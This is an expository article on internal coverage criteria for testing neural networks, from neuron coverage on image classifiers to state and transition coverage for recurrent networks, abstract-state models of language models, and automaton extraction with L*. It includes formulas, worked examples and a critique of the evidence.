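# Internal coverage criteria for testing recurrent, transformer and language models

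## What does it mean for a test suite to cover a neural network?

Internal coverage criteria measure how much of a neural network's internal activity a set of tests has exercised. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers have long recorded which parts of a program their tests run. A neural network passes an input through layers of simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron outputs a number, called its activation, which depends on the outputs of earlier neurons and on weights set during training. Since 2017 researchers have proposed many coverage criteria, first for image classifiers, then for networks that process sequences, and most recently for language models.

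A test suite is the set of inputs on which a tester runs the system. A failure is an output that is wrong or unacceptable by the test's standard. A coverage criterion specifies countable items inside the system and defines when a test covers one. Coverage is the share of those items that the suite covers.

### Coverage in ordinary code

Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that the tests have run. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes the tests have produced at the program's decision points. If a program has a single "if" block and no "else", one test that makes the condition true runs every line, so statement coverage is 100 percent, but branch coverage is 50 percent because no test has made the program skip the block. Path coverage counts whole routes through the program. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan,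 Tao and colleagues, 2020) orders criteria in the usual way, calling one stronger than another if full coverage by the first guarantees full coverage by the second. Some industries require set levels of coverage. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C, that requires 100 percent statement coverage for software at two critical levels.

These numbers have a clear meaning because tests cannot reveal a bug in a line they never run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a program that misbehaves only when its input is 0xdeadbeef, one of about 4.3 billion 32-bit values. Random tests will almost certainly miss that value, but a coverage report will show that the faulty line never ran. Coverage is weaker evidence that the lines a suite did run are correct, because a test can run a faulty line with values that happen to produce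 the right answer.

Testers use coverage in three ways. They measure test adequacy, which is whether a suite is thorough enough for its purpose. They guide the search for new tests by altering existing inputs and keeping the versions that raise coverage. They also decide when to stop testing by setting a coverage level to reach. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers on neural networks, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) found all three uses, along with a shared assumption that broader coverage makes tests more likely to uncover errors.

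Each use of coverage needs different evidence. Using it to judge test suites requires evidence that suites with more coverage tend to be better. Using it to guide testing requires evidence that increasing coverage finds failures faster than some other method given the same computing time. Using it to decide when to stop testing requires the strongest evidence, because coverage must then provide information about failures that nobody has found yet.

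### Why a neuron is not a line of code

Code coverage is useless for neural networks. Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks, and each time the inputs executed 100 percent of the lines in the Python code behind the network. A network's behavior comes from its weights, and the same few lines of code apply those weights to every input. Pei and colleagues proposed measuring coverage of neurons instead, and the same ten inputs never covered more than 34 percent of a network's neurons.

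The analogy with code is loose, though, because a program skips the lines it does not need, whereas a conventional network computes every neuron on every input. An "uncovered" neuron has run in every test, but its output has stayed below a threshold that the tester chose. The closest match to an unexecuted line is a neuron whose output is exactly zero, because it passes nothing on to later layers. There is no natural cut-off above zero, since a neuron with an output of 0.4 influences the result in the same way whether the threshold is 0.3 or 0.5.

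Faults in a neural network are not located in single neurons the way bugs are located in lines of code. Yan and colleagues point out that running a new statement is a discrete event that exercises new functionality, while the meaning of a network's internal state may lie in the whole pattern of activations. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, add that many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, and show visualizations that combine cats, foxes and cars. They argue that even if every neuron detected one clean feature, *n* neurons that are each on or off would have 2^*n* possible patterns, and coverage could reach its maximum with only one of them. For example, a single photograph of a vehicle and a stop sign would cover both the vehicle neuron and the stop-sign neuron without testing how the network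 handles a stop sign on an empty road.

### Networks that process sequences

Researchers wrote the first criteria for feedforward networks, where each neuron outputs one number per input. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state, a vector of activations, from each step to the next:

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

Here x_t is the item at step *t*, h_(t−1) is the hidden state after the previous step, and *f* is the same trained function at every step. A twenty-word sentence produces twenty hidden states, so a criterion could count individual activations, whole states, or moves from one state to another. Ma and colleagues dealt with recurrent networks in a footnote, by unrolling the network to a certain depth and treating the whole sequence as one input.

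A transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads each compute weights that determine how much every token draws on the others. A block of neurons then transforms the result at each position. A model that generates text repeats this process for each new token. Activations therefore vary by layer, position and generation step, and testers can reasonably define a neuron in more than one way.

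### How the criteria count

Write φ(x, n) for the activation of neuron *n* on input *x*, *T* for the test suite and *N* for the set of neurons. Neuron coverage (NC) is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one test:

NC(T) = (number of neurons with φ(x, n) > t for some x in T) / |N|

Pei and colleagues print this formula with "for all" inputs in place of "for some", but their experiments count a neuron as soon as one input activates it. Where layers differ in range, they first rescale each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1. Coverage depends heavily on *t*. Across the eight networks that Harel-Canada and colleagues studied, the unaltered test images covered an average of 85.6 percent of neurons at a threshold of 0, 22.8 percent at 0.2 and 1.2 percent at 0.75.

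*DeepGauge* replaced the common threshold with a range for each neuron. Its procedure runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest output of every neuron, low_n and high_n. For k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), the tester cuts that range into *k* equal sections and counts the sections that the tests hit:

KMNC(T) = (sections hit, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

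Ma and colleagues call outputs outside a neuron's training range its corner-case region. This region has two parts, one below low_n and one above high_n. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) is the number of these parts that the tests reach, divided by 2 × |N|. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) is the number of upper parts reached, divided by |N|. Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC), which doesn't use the training range, is the share of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one test.

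Neural coverage (NLC), a newer measure that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, is based on neurons jointly. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Within each layer, every pair of neurons has a covariance, which measures how far their activations rise and fall together over the test suite. A neuron paired with itself contributes its variance. The NLC score is the sum of the absolute values of these covariances over all layers. It is large when a suite makes activations vary widely, and it has no upper limit, so it is not a proportion.

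A small example shows how far these measures can differ on the same tests. Three inputs pass through one layer of four neurons, each of whose outputs ranged from 0 to 1 in training. The example uses *t* = 0.5 and *k* = 4, so the sections meet at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Input 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
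| Input 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Sections hit | 1 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 |

Only neurons A and C exceed 0.5 at least once, so NC is 2/4, or 50 percent. Input 1 alone achieves that. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 adds B and raises NC to 75 percent, and lowering it to 0.15 raises NC to 100 percent, on the same three tests.

KMNC has 16 sections to cover. Input 1 covers one section in each of the four neurons. Input 2 adds section 2 of B and section 1 of C. Input 3 adds only section 1 of A, because C's output of 1.1 falls outside the training range. KMNC is therefore 7/16, or about 44 percent. The same output of 1.1 gives an NBC of 1/8 and a SNAC of 1/4. With *k* = 1, TKNC is 2/4, because A is the most active neuron on inputs 1 and 2, and C is the most active on input 3.

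NLC for this layer is about 0.65. Adding a fourth input on which every neuron outputs exactly its average over the first three shrinks the covariances by a quarter and lowers NLC to about 0.49, even though the first three inputs are still in the suite. None of the other scores can fall when a suite grows. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) make it a central objection to NLC that it is not monotonic and that its value can depend on the order of the tests. They also question how the 2023 experiments decided which test suites should rank above others.

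### The suite-size confound

Adding tests to a suite never lowers NC, KMNC or related coverage measures, and it never lowers the number of failures found. Coverage and failures will therefore correlate across suites of different sizes, even if coverage adds no information beyond suite size. For example, a thousand random inputs will usually reach higher coverage and find more failures than ten. This suite-size confound affects every claim that coverage predicts failures.

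In *Coverage is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes found a modest link between code coverage and fault detection in ordinary programs when they compared suites with the same number of tests. Later replies objected to holding size fixed. They argued that testers raise coverage by adding tests, so size is part of how coverage improves fault detection, and controlling for it means comparing suites that nobody would build. The question was still open when the main studies of neural networks appeared. In papers at the same conference in November 2020, Yan and colleagues called the correlation between code coverage and software quality well established, while Harel-Canada and colleagues cited Inozemtseva and Holmes as grounds for doubting it.

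The *DeepGauge* experiments changed the size of the test suite along with the kind of input in it. Ma and colleagues took the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and added 10,000 adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network's output becomes wrong. On one small network, KMNC rose from 39.7 to 52.3 percent and NBC from 9.1 to 16.2 percent. They took the increase as a sign that higher coverage goes with a higher chance of finding defects. But the suite had doubled, and they did not report how much another 10,000 ordinary digits would have raised coverage. The problem is clearer in their experiment on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, where they used 5,000 images and divided each neuron's range into *k* = 10,000 sections. One image can hit only one section per neuron, so KMNC could not have exceeded 50 percent with the original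 images. Doubling the suite raised that maximum to 100 percent, whatever the new images contained.

Yan and colleagues ran the missing comparison between ordinary and adversarial images for another *DeepGauge* measure, the number of distinct combinations of most-active neurons across all layers. Ordinary images raised this number almost exactly as fast as adversarial ones, and the researchers concluded that the measure is nearly equivalent to counting the samples.

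### The dispute over image networks

The case for neuron coverage began with *DeepXplore*, a search method that alters an image both to make several networks trained for the same task disagree about it and to push a neuron that no test has yet activated past the threshold. The method found thousands of errors, and its inputs covered 34.4 percent more neurons on average than the same number of randomly chosen ones. The comparison controls for suite size, but it shows only that searching for coverage raises coverage. The errors may have come entirely from the search for disagreement. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. They argued that adversarial examples lie throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, so a search aimed at errors will find them with or without high coverage.

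Two larger studies followed in 2020. Harel-Canada and colleagues built 2,095 suites of 100 images each, using standard attack algorithms with an extra term that rewards evenly spread activations. Of 64 correlations between NC and the rate of successful attacks, 2 were strong and positive and 33 were negative. The extra term competes with the attack, and average success fell from 65 percent without it to 35 percent at its heaviest weight. The study is therefore better evidence about using coverage to guide test generation than about using it to rank existing suites. Yan and colleagues retrained networks on sets of images chosen to raise coverage step by step, but the networks' resistance to attack did not rise along with coverage. They also wrote an attack that limits any change in coverage, and it still succeeded almost every time. This result is stronger evidence against using coverage to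 decide when to stop testing, since it means that many failures remain even when coverage has stopped rising.

Defenders reply that coverage was meant to measure diversity, and that the number of failures is the wrong measure because a tester can produce any number of near-copies of one failure. Pei and colleagues made this argument from the start. In three runs on MNIST, adding the coverage objective produced fewer images that caused disagreements (776 instead of 871 in one run), but those images were farther on average from the originals. That distance is an imperfect measure of diversity, since a badly distorted image is also far from its original. Their comparison of pairs of digits is better evidence. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 of some 84 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared about 46. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System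 Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, agreed that all the existing criteria aim at diversity, but thought it more useful to measure how far a test's activations are from those of the training data.

Coverage may well reflect the variety of a test suite collected for other reasons, but it is a less reliable sign of variety when tests are generated to increase it. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 images of each digit, all of which the network classified correctly, and altered them to raise neuron coverage (NC) by about 40 percent. The suite lost most of the variety in its outputs, with the network labeling 45 percent of the altered images as eights, the digit that activated the most neurons before the changes.

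All of these networks are now outdated, and some were very small. The three MNIST networks in *DeepXplore* and *DeepGauge* have between 52 and 268 neurons. Work on image networks continues, mostly on using coverage to guide test generation. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) compared seven criteria in 84 set-ups and found that none consistently gave the best results when they retrained networks on the generated tests. Running times differed far more, averaging more than two days for a run guided by KMNC and about two hours for the fastest criterion, which does not monitor individual neurons.

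Researchers designing coverage criteria for sequence models started from this work, including its thresholds, training ranges and use of adversarial examples as stand-ins for failures. They had little evidence from text. Ren and colleagues name only two earlier efforts that dealt with text, NLC and DeepCruiser, and both focused mainly on simpler models such as recurrent networks.

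## How are the states and transitions of a recurrent network counted?

Neuron coverage counts each neuron only once, but a recurrent network computes new activations for the same neurons at every step. A neuron therefore has twenty chances to pass the threshold during a twenty-word sentence, and the score is the same whether it passes at the first word or the last. The score also ignores the order of the hidden states. If one sentence takes the network through states A, B and C, and another takes it through C, B and A, both cover the same neurons, even though the network ends in different states and may give different answers.

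Unrolling the network gives every step its own copy of each neuron. *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that the number of layers then depends on the length of the input, so the total number of neurons changes from one test to the next. *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) added that the layers of an unrolled network have no fixed role. The fifth step of a recurrent network may fall in the middle of one sentence and at the end of another, whereas the fifth layer of an image network does the same kind of processing on every picture.

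DeepCruiser was the first set of coverage criteria written for recurrent networks, and DeepStellar is a revision of it by the same six researchers. Both count whole hidden states and the transitions between them.

### From hidden states to cells

A hidden state in a practical network is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and two inputs almost never produce exactly the same list. Both systems therefore group similar states before counting. The tester runs the training data through the trained network and stores the hidden state after every step. The states stored for one input form a trace. Du and colleagues did this for DeepSpeech 0.3.0, an open-source speech recognizer from Mozilla whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers. They used a random fifth of the training recordings and still collected about 90 billion numbers.

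Next comes principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The tester keeps the first *k* directions, so each hidden state becomes a point with *k* coordinates. The lowest and highest values recorded along direction *d*, lb_d and ub_d, set the ends of that axis, and the tester cuts the axis into *m* equal intervals. Counting from 0, interval *i* covers the values

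from lb_d + i × (ub_d − lb_d) / m to lb_d + (i + 1) × (ub_d − lb_d) / m

The intervals divide the space into m^k cells. Each cell is one abstract state, and the network is in that state whenever its hidden state falls inside the cell.

The traces then supply the transitions. If any training input took the network from a hidden state in cell *a* to one in cell *b* at the next step, there is a transition from *a* to *b*. A step that stays inside a cell counts as a transition from the cell to itself. The probability of a transition is its share of all the recorded steps that start in the same cell:

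P(a → b) = (recorded steps from a to b) / (all recorded steps from a)

DeepStellar models a recurrent network as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. DeepCruiser also divides the inputs into cells and keeps separate probabilities for each kind of input, which makes its model a Markov decision process. Both papers use the same three traces as an example, in which one state has four possible successors. The Markov chain gives each successor a probability of 1/4. DeepCruiser's model gives two of them a probability of 1/2 each after one kind of input.

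This construction discards a lot of information. PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, which need not be the ones that determine the output. Extreme values set the ends of each axis, so one unusual training input can widen every interval on it. The grid also separates nearly identical states that fall on either side of a border and merges states in opposite corners of a cell. Du and colleagues took the regular grid from earlier work by Omlin and Giles on extracting rules from recurrent networks. They preferred it to clustering, which groups nearby states, because clustering scales badly to state spaces of this size.

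### State and transition criteria

Write S_M for the set of cells that the training data visited and S_T for the set that the test suite visits. Basic state coverage (BSCov) is the share of the training cells that the tests reach:

BSCov(T) = |S_T ∩ S_M| / |S_M|

The bars mean the number of cells in a set, and ∩ is the set of cells that belong to both sets. Cells that no training input reached do not count, even if the tests visit them.

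Weighted state coverage (WSCov), which DeepStellar added, gives each cell *s* a weight w(s). By default the weight is the share of recorded training states that fell in the cell:

WSCov(T) = (sum of w(s) over S_T ∩ S_M) / (sum of w(s) over S_M)

Du and colleagues also tried inverted weights, under which the rarely visited cells count most.

For cells outside S_M there is *n*-step state boundary coverage (*n*-SBCov). The distance between two cells is the number of intervals between them, added up over all *k* axes. If B_n is the set of cells outside S_M that lie at most *n* steps from the nearest training cell, then

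n-SBCov(T) = |S_T ∩ B_n| / |B_n|

This extends the corner-case measures of *DeepGauge* from single neurons to whole states. A cell can belong to B_n even if each of its coordinates is within the range seen in training, because training may never have produced that combination.

Basic transition coverage (BTCov) uses D_M, the set of transitions in the training traces, and D_T, the set in the test traces:

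BTCov(T) = |D_T ∩ D_M| / |D_M|

A test that makes a transition visits the cells at both ends, so full BTCov guarantees full BSCov. The reverse does not hold, because tests can visit every cell and still miss many of the transitions between them.

Weighted transition coverage (WTCov) adds weights in the same way as WSCov. Du and colleagues define the default weight as the probability P(a → b), but their reported scores do not fit that definition. The probabilities out of each cell add up to 1, so every cell would have the same total weight and WTCov could hardly exceed BSCov. On one grid, however, they report a WTCov of 95.5 percent and a BSCov of 67.9 percent. The experiments probably weighted each transition by its share of all training transitions, which makes common transitions count more.

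DeepCruiser has two further criteria that use the kinds of input. Let X_M(s) be the set of input cells that the network received in state *s* during training, and X_T(s) the set it received there during testing. Input space coverage (ISCov) is

ISCov(T) = (sum of |X_T(s)| over S_T ∩ S_M) / (sum of |X_M(s)| over S_M)

As written, the numerator includes inputs that never occurred in that state during training, so the score can exceed 100 percent. Weighted input coverage (WICov) avoids this problem. For every state and kind of input that occurred in both training and testing, the tester adds up the training probabilities of the next states that the tests reached, then divides by the same denominator as in ISCov.

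### A worked example

Suppose a tester keeps two directions and cuts each into five intervals, which makes 25 cells. Training visits 12 of them. A test suite visits 9 of those 12 and 2 others. In the grid below, "both" marks a cell that training and the tests visited. Each number is the distance from an unvisited cell to the nearest training cell.

| | Interval 1 | Interval 2 | Interval 3 | Interval 4 | Interval 5 |
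|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval 1 | both | both | training only | 1 | 2 |
| Interval 2 | both | both | both | both | 1 |
| Interval 3 | 1 | both | both | training only | tests only (1) |
| Interval 4 | 2 | 1 | both | training only | 1 |
| Interval 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | tests only (2) |

The tests visit 9 of the 12 cells in the training region, so BSCov is 75 percent. If the three missed cells held only 2 percent of the recorded training states, WSCov would be 98 percent. The tests also visit one of the eight cells one step outside the training region, so 1-SBCov is 1/8, or 12.5 percent. They visit one of the four cells two steps outside, so 2-SBCov is 2/12 across both groups, or about 17 percent.

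Now suppose 30 different transitions occurred in training and 16 occur in the tests, 12 of which also occurred in training. BTCov is 12/30, or 40 percent. Of the other four transitions, two lead into the new cells and two connect familiar cells in an order that never occurred in training. The transitions into new cells raise *n*-SBCov, but the new transitions between familiar cells raise none of DeepStellar's scores, even though an unfamiliar sequence of familiar states is the kind of behavior that a count of single neurons misses.

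When a cell has several transitions, each one's probability is its share of the recorded steps that start in the cell. If six of ten steps stay in the cell, three go to a neighbor and one goes farther away, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Tests that trigger only the first and last of these cover two of the three transitions, which together account for 70 percent of the training steps from that cell.

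### How the grid sets the score

Each added direction multiplies the number of cells, m^k, by *m*. The number of possible transitions is the square of the number of cells, since any cell could in principle follow any other. Du and colleagues built 13 grids for each of four networks. The table shows six of those grids for DeepSpeech 0.1.1, which has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, and for a small LSTM that classifies MNIST digits. (An LSTM is a recurrent network whose gates control what it stores and forgets.) Both networks are long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to any network.

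| *k* | *m* | Cells | Possible transitions | DeepSpeech: states visited | DeepSpeech: transitions made | MNIST: states visited | MNIST: transitions made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 625 | 26 | 187 | 28 | 162 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 88 | 1,067 | 93 | 745 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million | 595 | 13,643 | 632 | 6,186 |
| 6 | 10 | 1 million | 1 trillion | 65,550 | 2,567,944 | 24,276 | 96,749 |
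| 6 | 20 | 64 million | 4.1 × 10^15 | 1,373,236 | 23,057,145 | 110,325 | 185,223 |
| 6 | 40 | 4.1 billion | 1.7 × 10^19 | 15,804,002 | 38,324,511 | 194,765 | 213,978 |

(The smallest grid has more visited states than cells, presumably because the software gave separate states to points on or beyond the outer edge.)

On the finest grid, the MNIST network has about 1.1 transitions per visited state. Almost every state has a single known successor, so the model is little more than a list of the training traces. On the coarsest grid, the network has nearly six transitions per state, but each state combines many different hidden states.

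The coverage of the same tests depends heavily on how many directions and intervals the tester chooses. A set of 100 recordings that DeepSpeech 0.1.1 transcribed correctly had a BSCov of 67.9 percent with three directions and ten intervals, 13.7 percent with six directions and ten intervals, and 1.7 percent with six directions and twenty intervals. Across the same settings, BTCov fell from 23.5 to 0.8 and then 0.1 percent. This set would meet a 60 percent state coverage requirement only with the first setting. In the DeepCruiser experiments, Du and colleagues kept three directions and raised the number of intervals from 10 to 100, and the BSCov of their 100 starting recordings fell from 26.1 to 5.5 percent.

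Boundary coverage depends even more on the number of directions. A cell has up to 24 others within three steps on a two-dimensional grid, and up to 376 on a six-dimensional one. Du and colleagues reported no score above 0.0 percent on 3-SBCov or 6-SBCov for any set of ordinary test inputs.

A finer grid distinguishes inputs better. Du and colleagues made 10,000 copies of 100 recordings, each with very small changes, and measured the overlap between each copy and its original as the share of all abstract states visited by either one that both visited. With 10 intervals per axis, more than 90 percent of the pairs had an overlap of at least 0.3. With 100 intervals, more than 85 percent had an overlap of 0.1 or less. At that resolution, most of what counts as new behavior is the same sentence with a little noise or a change of volume. On a coarse DeepStellar grid with three directions and five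 intervals, the sentences "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature" had an overlap of 0.71 in states and 0.64 in transitions.

Du and colleagues tested the coverage criteria using the grids that responded most to small changes in the input. This is a reasonable way to choose a sensitive measure, but it does not distinguish the changes that lead to failures from the ones that don't matter.

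### Generating tests from coverage

Both systems use coverage to generate tests. The search starts with a queue of inputs that the network handles correctly. In each round, the program takes an input from the queue, applies a randomly chosen alteration, runs the network on the result and finds which cells the network's hidden states fall in. If the output is wrong, the program records the altered input as a failure and keeps it out of the queue. If the output is right, the program adds the altered input to the queue when it reaches a state or transition that the queue has not yet covered, and discards it otherwise.

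The program also needs the right output for each altered input. DeepCruiser alters audio in eight ways, such as adding noise or changing the speed, within limits meant to keep the words recognizable to a listener. Because distortions add up, Du and colleagues allowed at most one change each to a recording's volume, speed and clarity. They counted a result as a failure when the transcript's error rate passed a set threshold.

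When an altered input visits only covered cells but in a different order, the program drops it under BSCov but keeps it under BTCov if the order includes a training transition that the queue has not yet covered. The grid also affects which inputs are kept. When starting coverage is only 5.5 percent, almost any altered recording may reach an uncovered cell, so the criterion may reject few of them. According to Guo and colleagues, such searches end at a preset level of coverage or when the computing budget runs out. Du and colleagues gave each DeepStellar search six hours, by which time coverage had nearly stopped rising.

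### Abstract states in language models

Several groups have since built abstract-state models of language models, but to detect bad outputs rather than to score test suites. Abstract states suit a transformer less well than a recurrent network, whose next hidden state depends only on the current one and the next input item. A transformer's attention heads draw on every earlier token, so the vector at one position leaves out much of what determines the vector at the next.

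In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) treated the outputs of the transformer's layers at each token as the hidden state. For Llama-7b, which has 32 layers of 4,096 numbers, this is 131,072 numbers per token. They reduced the hidden states with PCA, then grouped the reduced states into abstract states using either a grid or clusters. With the grid, they could also combine two or three consecutive tokens into one state to include more of the recent past. To detect false answers, they gave each abstract state the average truthfulness of the answers that had passed through it, then scored a new answer by averaging the values of its states. They tried 180 settings on three models of 7 or 13 billion parameters, which newer models have since replaced.

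Their largest grid, with ten directions and fifteen intervals, has about 577 billion cells, most of which must be empty. Song and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random bad output as more suspicious than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. As they made a five-dimensional grid finer, AUC first rose and then dropped to 0.5. When they used clusters instead, AUC peaked at around 1,000 states. LUNA also has a metric named coverage, but it is the share of abstract states that are new in the test data. A low value is good because it means that the model of states is complete. Across ten combinations of model and task, this metric's correlation with AUC ranged from −0.33 to 0.42, so although it is related to state coverage, it did not reliably indicate how well the states helped detect bad outputs.

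*PoLLMgraph* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimated one set of transition probabilities from true answers and another from false ones, then classified a new answer by which set made its trace more likely. On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite false answers, the AUC for Llama2-13B was 0.69 with a grid and 0.73 with clusters. These rose to 0.87 and 0.88, respectively, with a hidden Markov model, which adds a second layer of unobserved states behind the abstract ones. Song and colleagues, however, had found that plain Markov chains did better than hidden Markov models on every task. This disagreement leaves testers without a settled method, though it may have arisen because the two groups linked states to truthfulness in different ways.

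Wei, Wu and Sun (2025), in *ReGA*, argued that universal models of this kind need too many states, from hundreds to millions in LUNA's case. They used only 32 clusters and eight directions, which they drew from a middle layer's responses to safe and harmful text. They counted transitions only in safe text, so an improbable transition serves as a warning. The average AUC for telling harmful prompts from safe ones was 0.975 across six models of about 7 billion parameters. However, the states describe the model's behavior only where it bears on safety.

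On ordinary text, it is hard to check whether such states describe a transformer accurately, because the true internal states are unknown. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) instead uses sequences from artificial processes whose hidden states and transition probabilities are known. Abstract states from a trained transformer recovered the transitions clearly better than those from an untrained one when the hidden states were moderately easy to infer from the sequence, but had no advantage when the hidden states were hard to infer. The paper considers it unsupported to describe the transformer's whole computation as a Markov chain over abstract states.

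Song and colleagues list test generation among the possible later uses of LUNA's states, which come from task datasets. To turn these states into a coverage criterion, a tester would also need a substitute for S_M. Du and colleagues could take S_M from the training data, but a language model's training text is often secret or too large to run through the model again. BSCov on a language model would therefore measure the share of the states reached by the tester's own reference sample that the tests also reached, and the score would depend on the sample chosen.

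## Can an automaton extracted from a recurrent network guide its testing?

DeepStellar's Markov chain gives the probability of each move between abstract states, but it does not record which input causes a move or predict the network's output. A deterministic finite automaton does both. It has a finite alphabet of symbols, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. The automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts it if it ends in an accepting state. The strings it accepts make up its language, and a language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in that language.

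For example, an automaton that accepts exactly the strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's needs two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", which is the accepting state. Each a switches the state, and each b leaves it unchanged.

Extraction starts from a trained network that accepts or rejects strings and looks for an automaton that gives the same answers. The automaton should describe what the network does, including any mistakes, even if that differs from the rule its developers wanted it to learn.

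### Grouping hidden states

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided the range of each of a network's eight state neurons into *q* equal intervals, forming the kind of grid that DeepStellar later adopted. Their program starts from the network's initial hidden state and tries every symbol, then does the same from each state it reaches. Each new cell becomes a state of the automaton. When the program returns to a cell it has already visited, it records the transition and stops exploring that branch. The first hidden state to reach a cell represents all the others in it. A standard algorithm then merges any automaton states that behave identically on all further input. Different values of *q* can give different automata, and Omlin and Giles aimed for the smallest value whose automaton explained the training strings.

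The method works only if hidden states with the same role lie close together. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) checked this on 1,350 networks trained on regular languages whose correct automata were known. In most cases, clusters of hidden states matched the automaton's states. The match can weaken as strings get longer. In the 1996 study by Omlin and Giles, networks trained on 1,000 strings misclassified 0.84 percent of strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.6 percent of random strings of 100 symbols. Omlin and Giles attributed the difference to the internal states becoming less stable.

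The number of groups also matters. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reports that extraction never gives the right automaton when there are fewer clusters than the automaton has states. Too many groups can keep extraction from finishing. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried the grid with *q* = 2 on larger networks, where it has at least 2^50 cells, and could not extract a complete automaton in 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states and could process almost no strings of 1,000 symbols. They often agreed with the network on over 99 percent of the strings they could process, but this may only mean that nearly every hidden state had its own cell.

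### Learning by queries

Weiss and colleagues avoided choosing a grid in advance by using L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a language from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a particular string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it is not, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton classifies wrongly. When the teacher is a network, answering a membership query means running the network on the string.

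Suppose developers want a network to accept strings with an even number of a's, but none of their training strings has more than two a's. The network learns to reject strings with exactly one a and accept everything else, which fits the training data. L* first tries the empty string, a and b. The network accepts the empty string and b but rejects a, so a must lead to a second state. L* then tries aa, which the network accepts, and ab, which it rejects. So far aa looks like the empty string and ab looks like a. L* now has a next state for every state and symbol, and it proposes the two-state automaton described above.

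If the network had learned the intended rule, L* would stop here. Instead the teacher can return aaa, which the network accepts and the automaton rejects. From this counterexample L* works out that it wrongly merged aa with the empty string. Adding one more a to the empty string gives a string the network rejects, while adding one to aa gives a string it accepts. L* therefore checks every string both alone and with an extra a:

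| String | Accepted alone? | Accepted with one more a? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no a's |
| b | yes | no | no a's |
| a | no | yes | one a |
| ab | no | yes | one a |
| aa | yes | yes | two or more a's |
| aaa | yes | yes | two or more a's |
| aab | yes | yes | two or more a's |

The new automaton has three states and matches the network exactly. In general, two strings belong in the same state if no continuation makes the network classify them differently. A language is regular if and only if this rule sorts all strings into a finite number of groups.

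The string aaa is also a failure, because the network accepts it despite its odd number of a's. The first automaton happened to match the intended rule, so its disagreement with the network exposed the mistake. A counterexample can also come from an error in the automaton, so the tester has to check each one against the intended rule.

### Checking a proposed automaton

Nobody can run a network on infinitely many strings, so the answer to an equivalence query is an approximation. Weiss and colleagues keep a second, rougher automaton, which they build by dividing the hidden states into groups, starting with a single group. When the two automata disagree about a string, the program checks both against the network's output. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the rougher one is wrong, the program splits one of its groups. Every counterexample is therefore genuine,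 but agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud use the same general approach but divide the hidden states with hyperplanes.

Random sampling is simpler and does not require access to hidden states. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, calculate how many random inputs to try at the *i*-th equivalence query:

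n(i) = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

If the network and the automaton agree on all the sampled inputs, L* stops. The probability that it stops with an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of inputs is at most δ. With ε = 1 percent and δ = 5 percent, the first query needs 369 inputs. With ε = one in a million and the same δ, it needs about 3.7 million. The guarantee applies only to the distribution that the inputs are sampled from, so it gives no assurance about unusual inputs that the sampler rarely produces.

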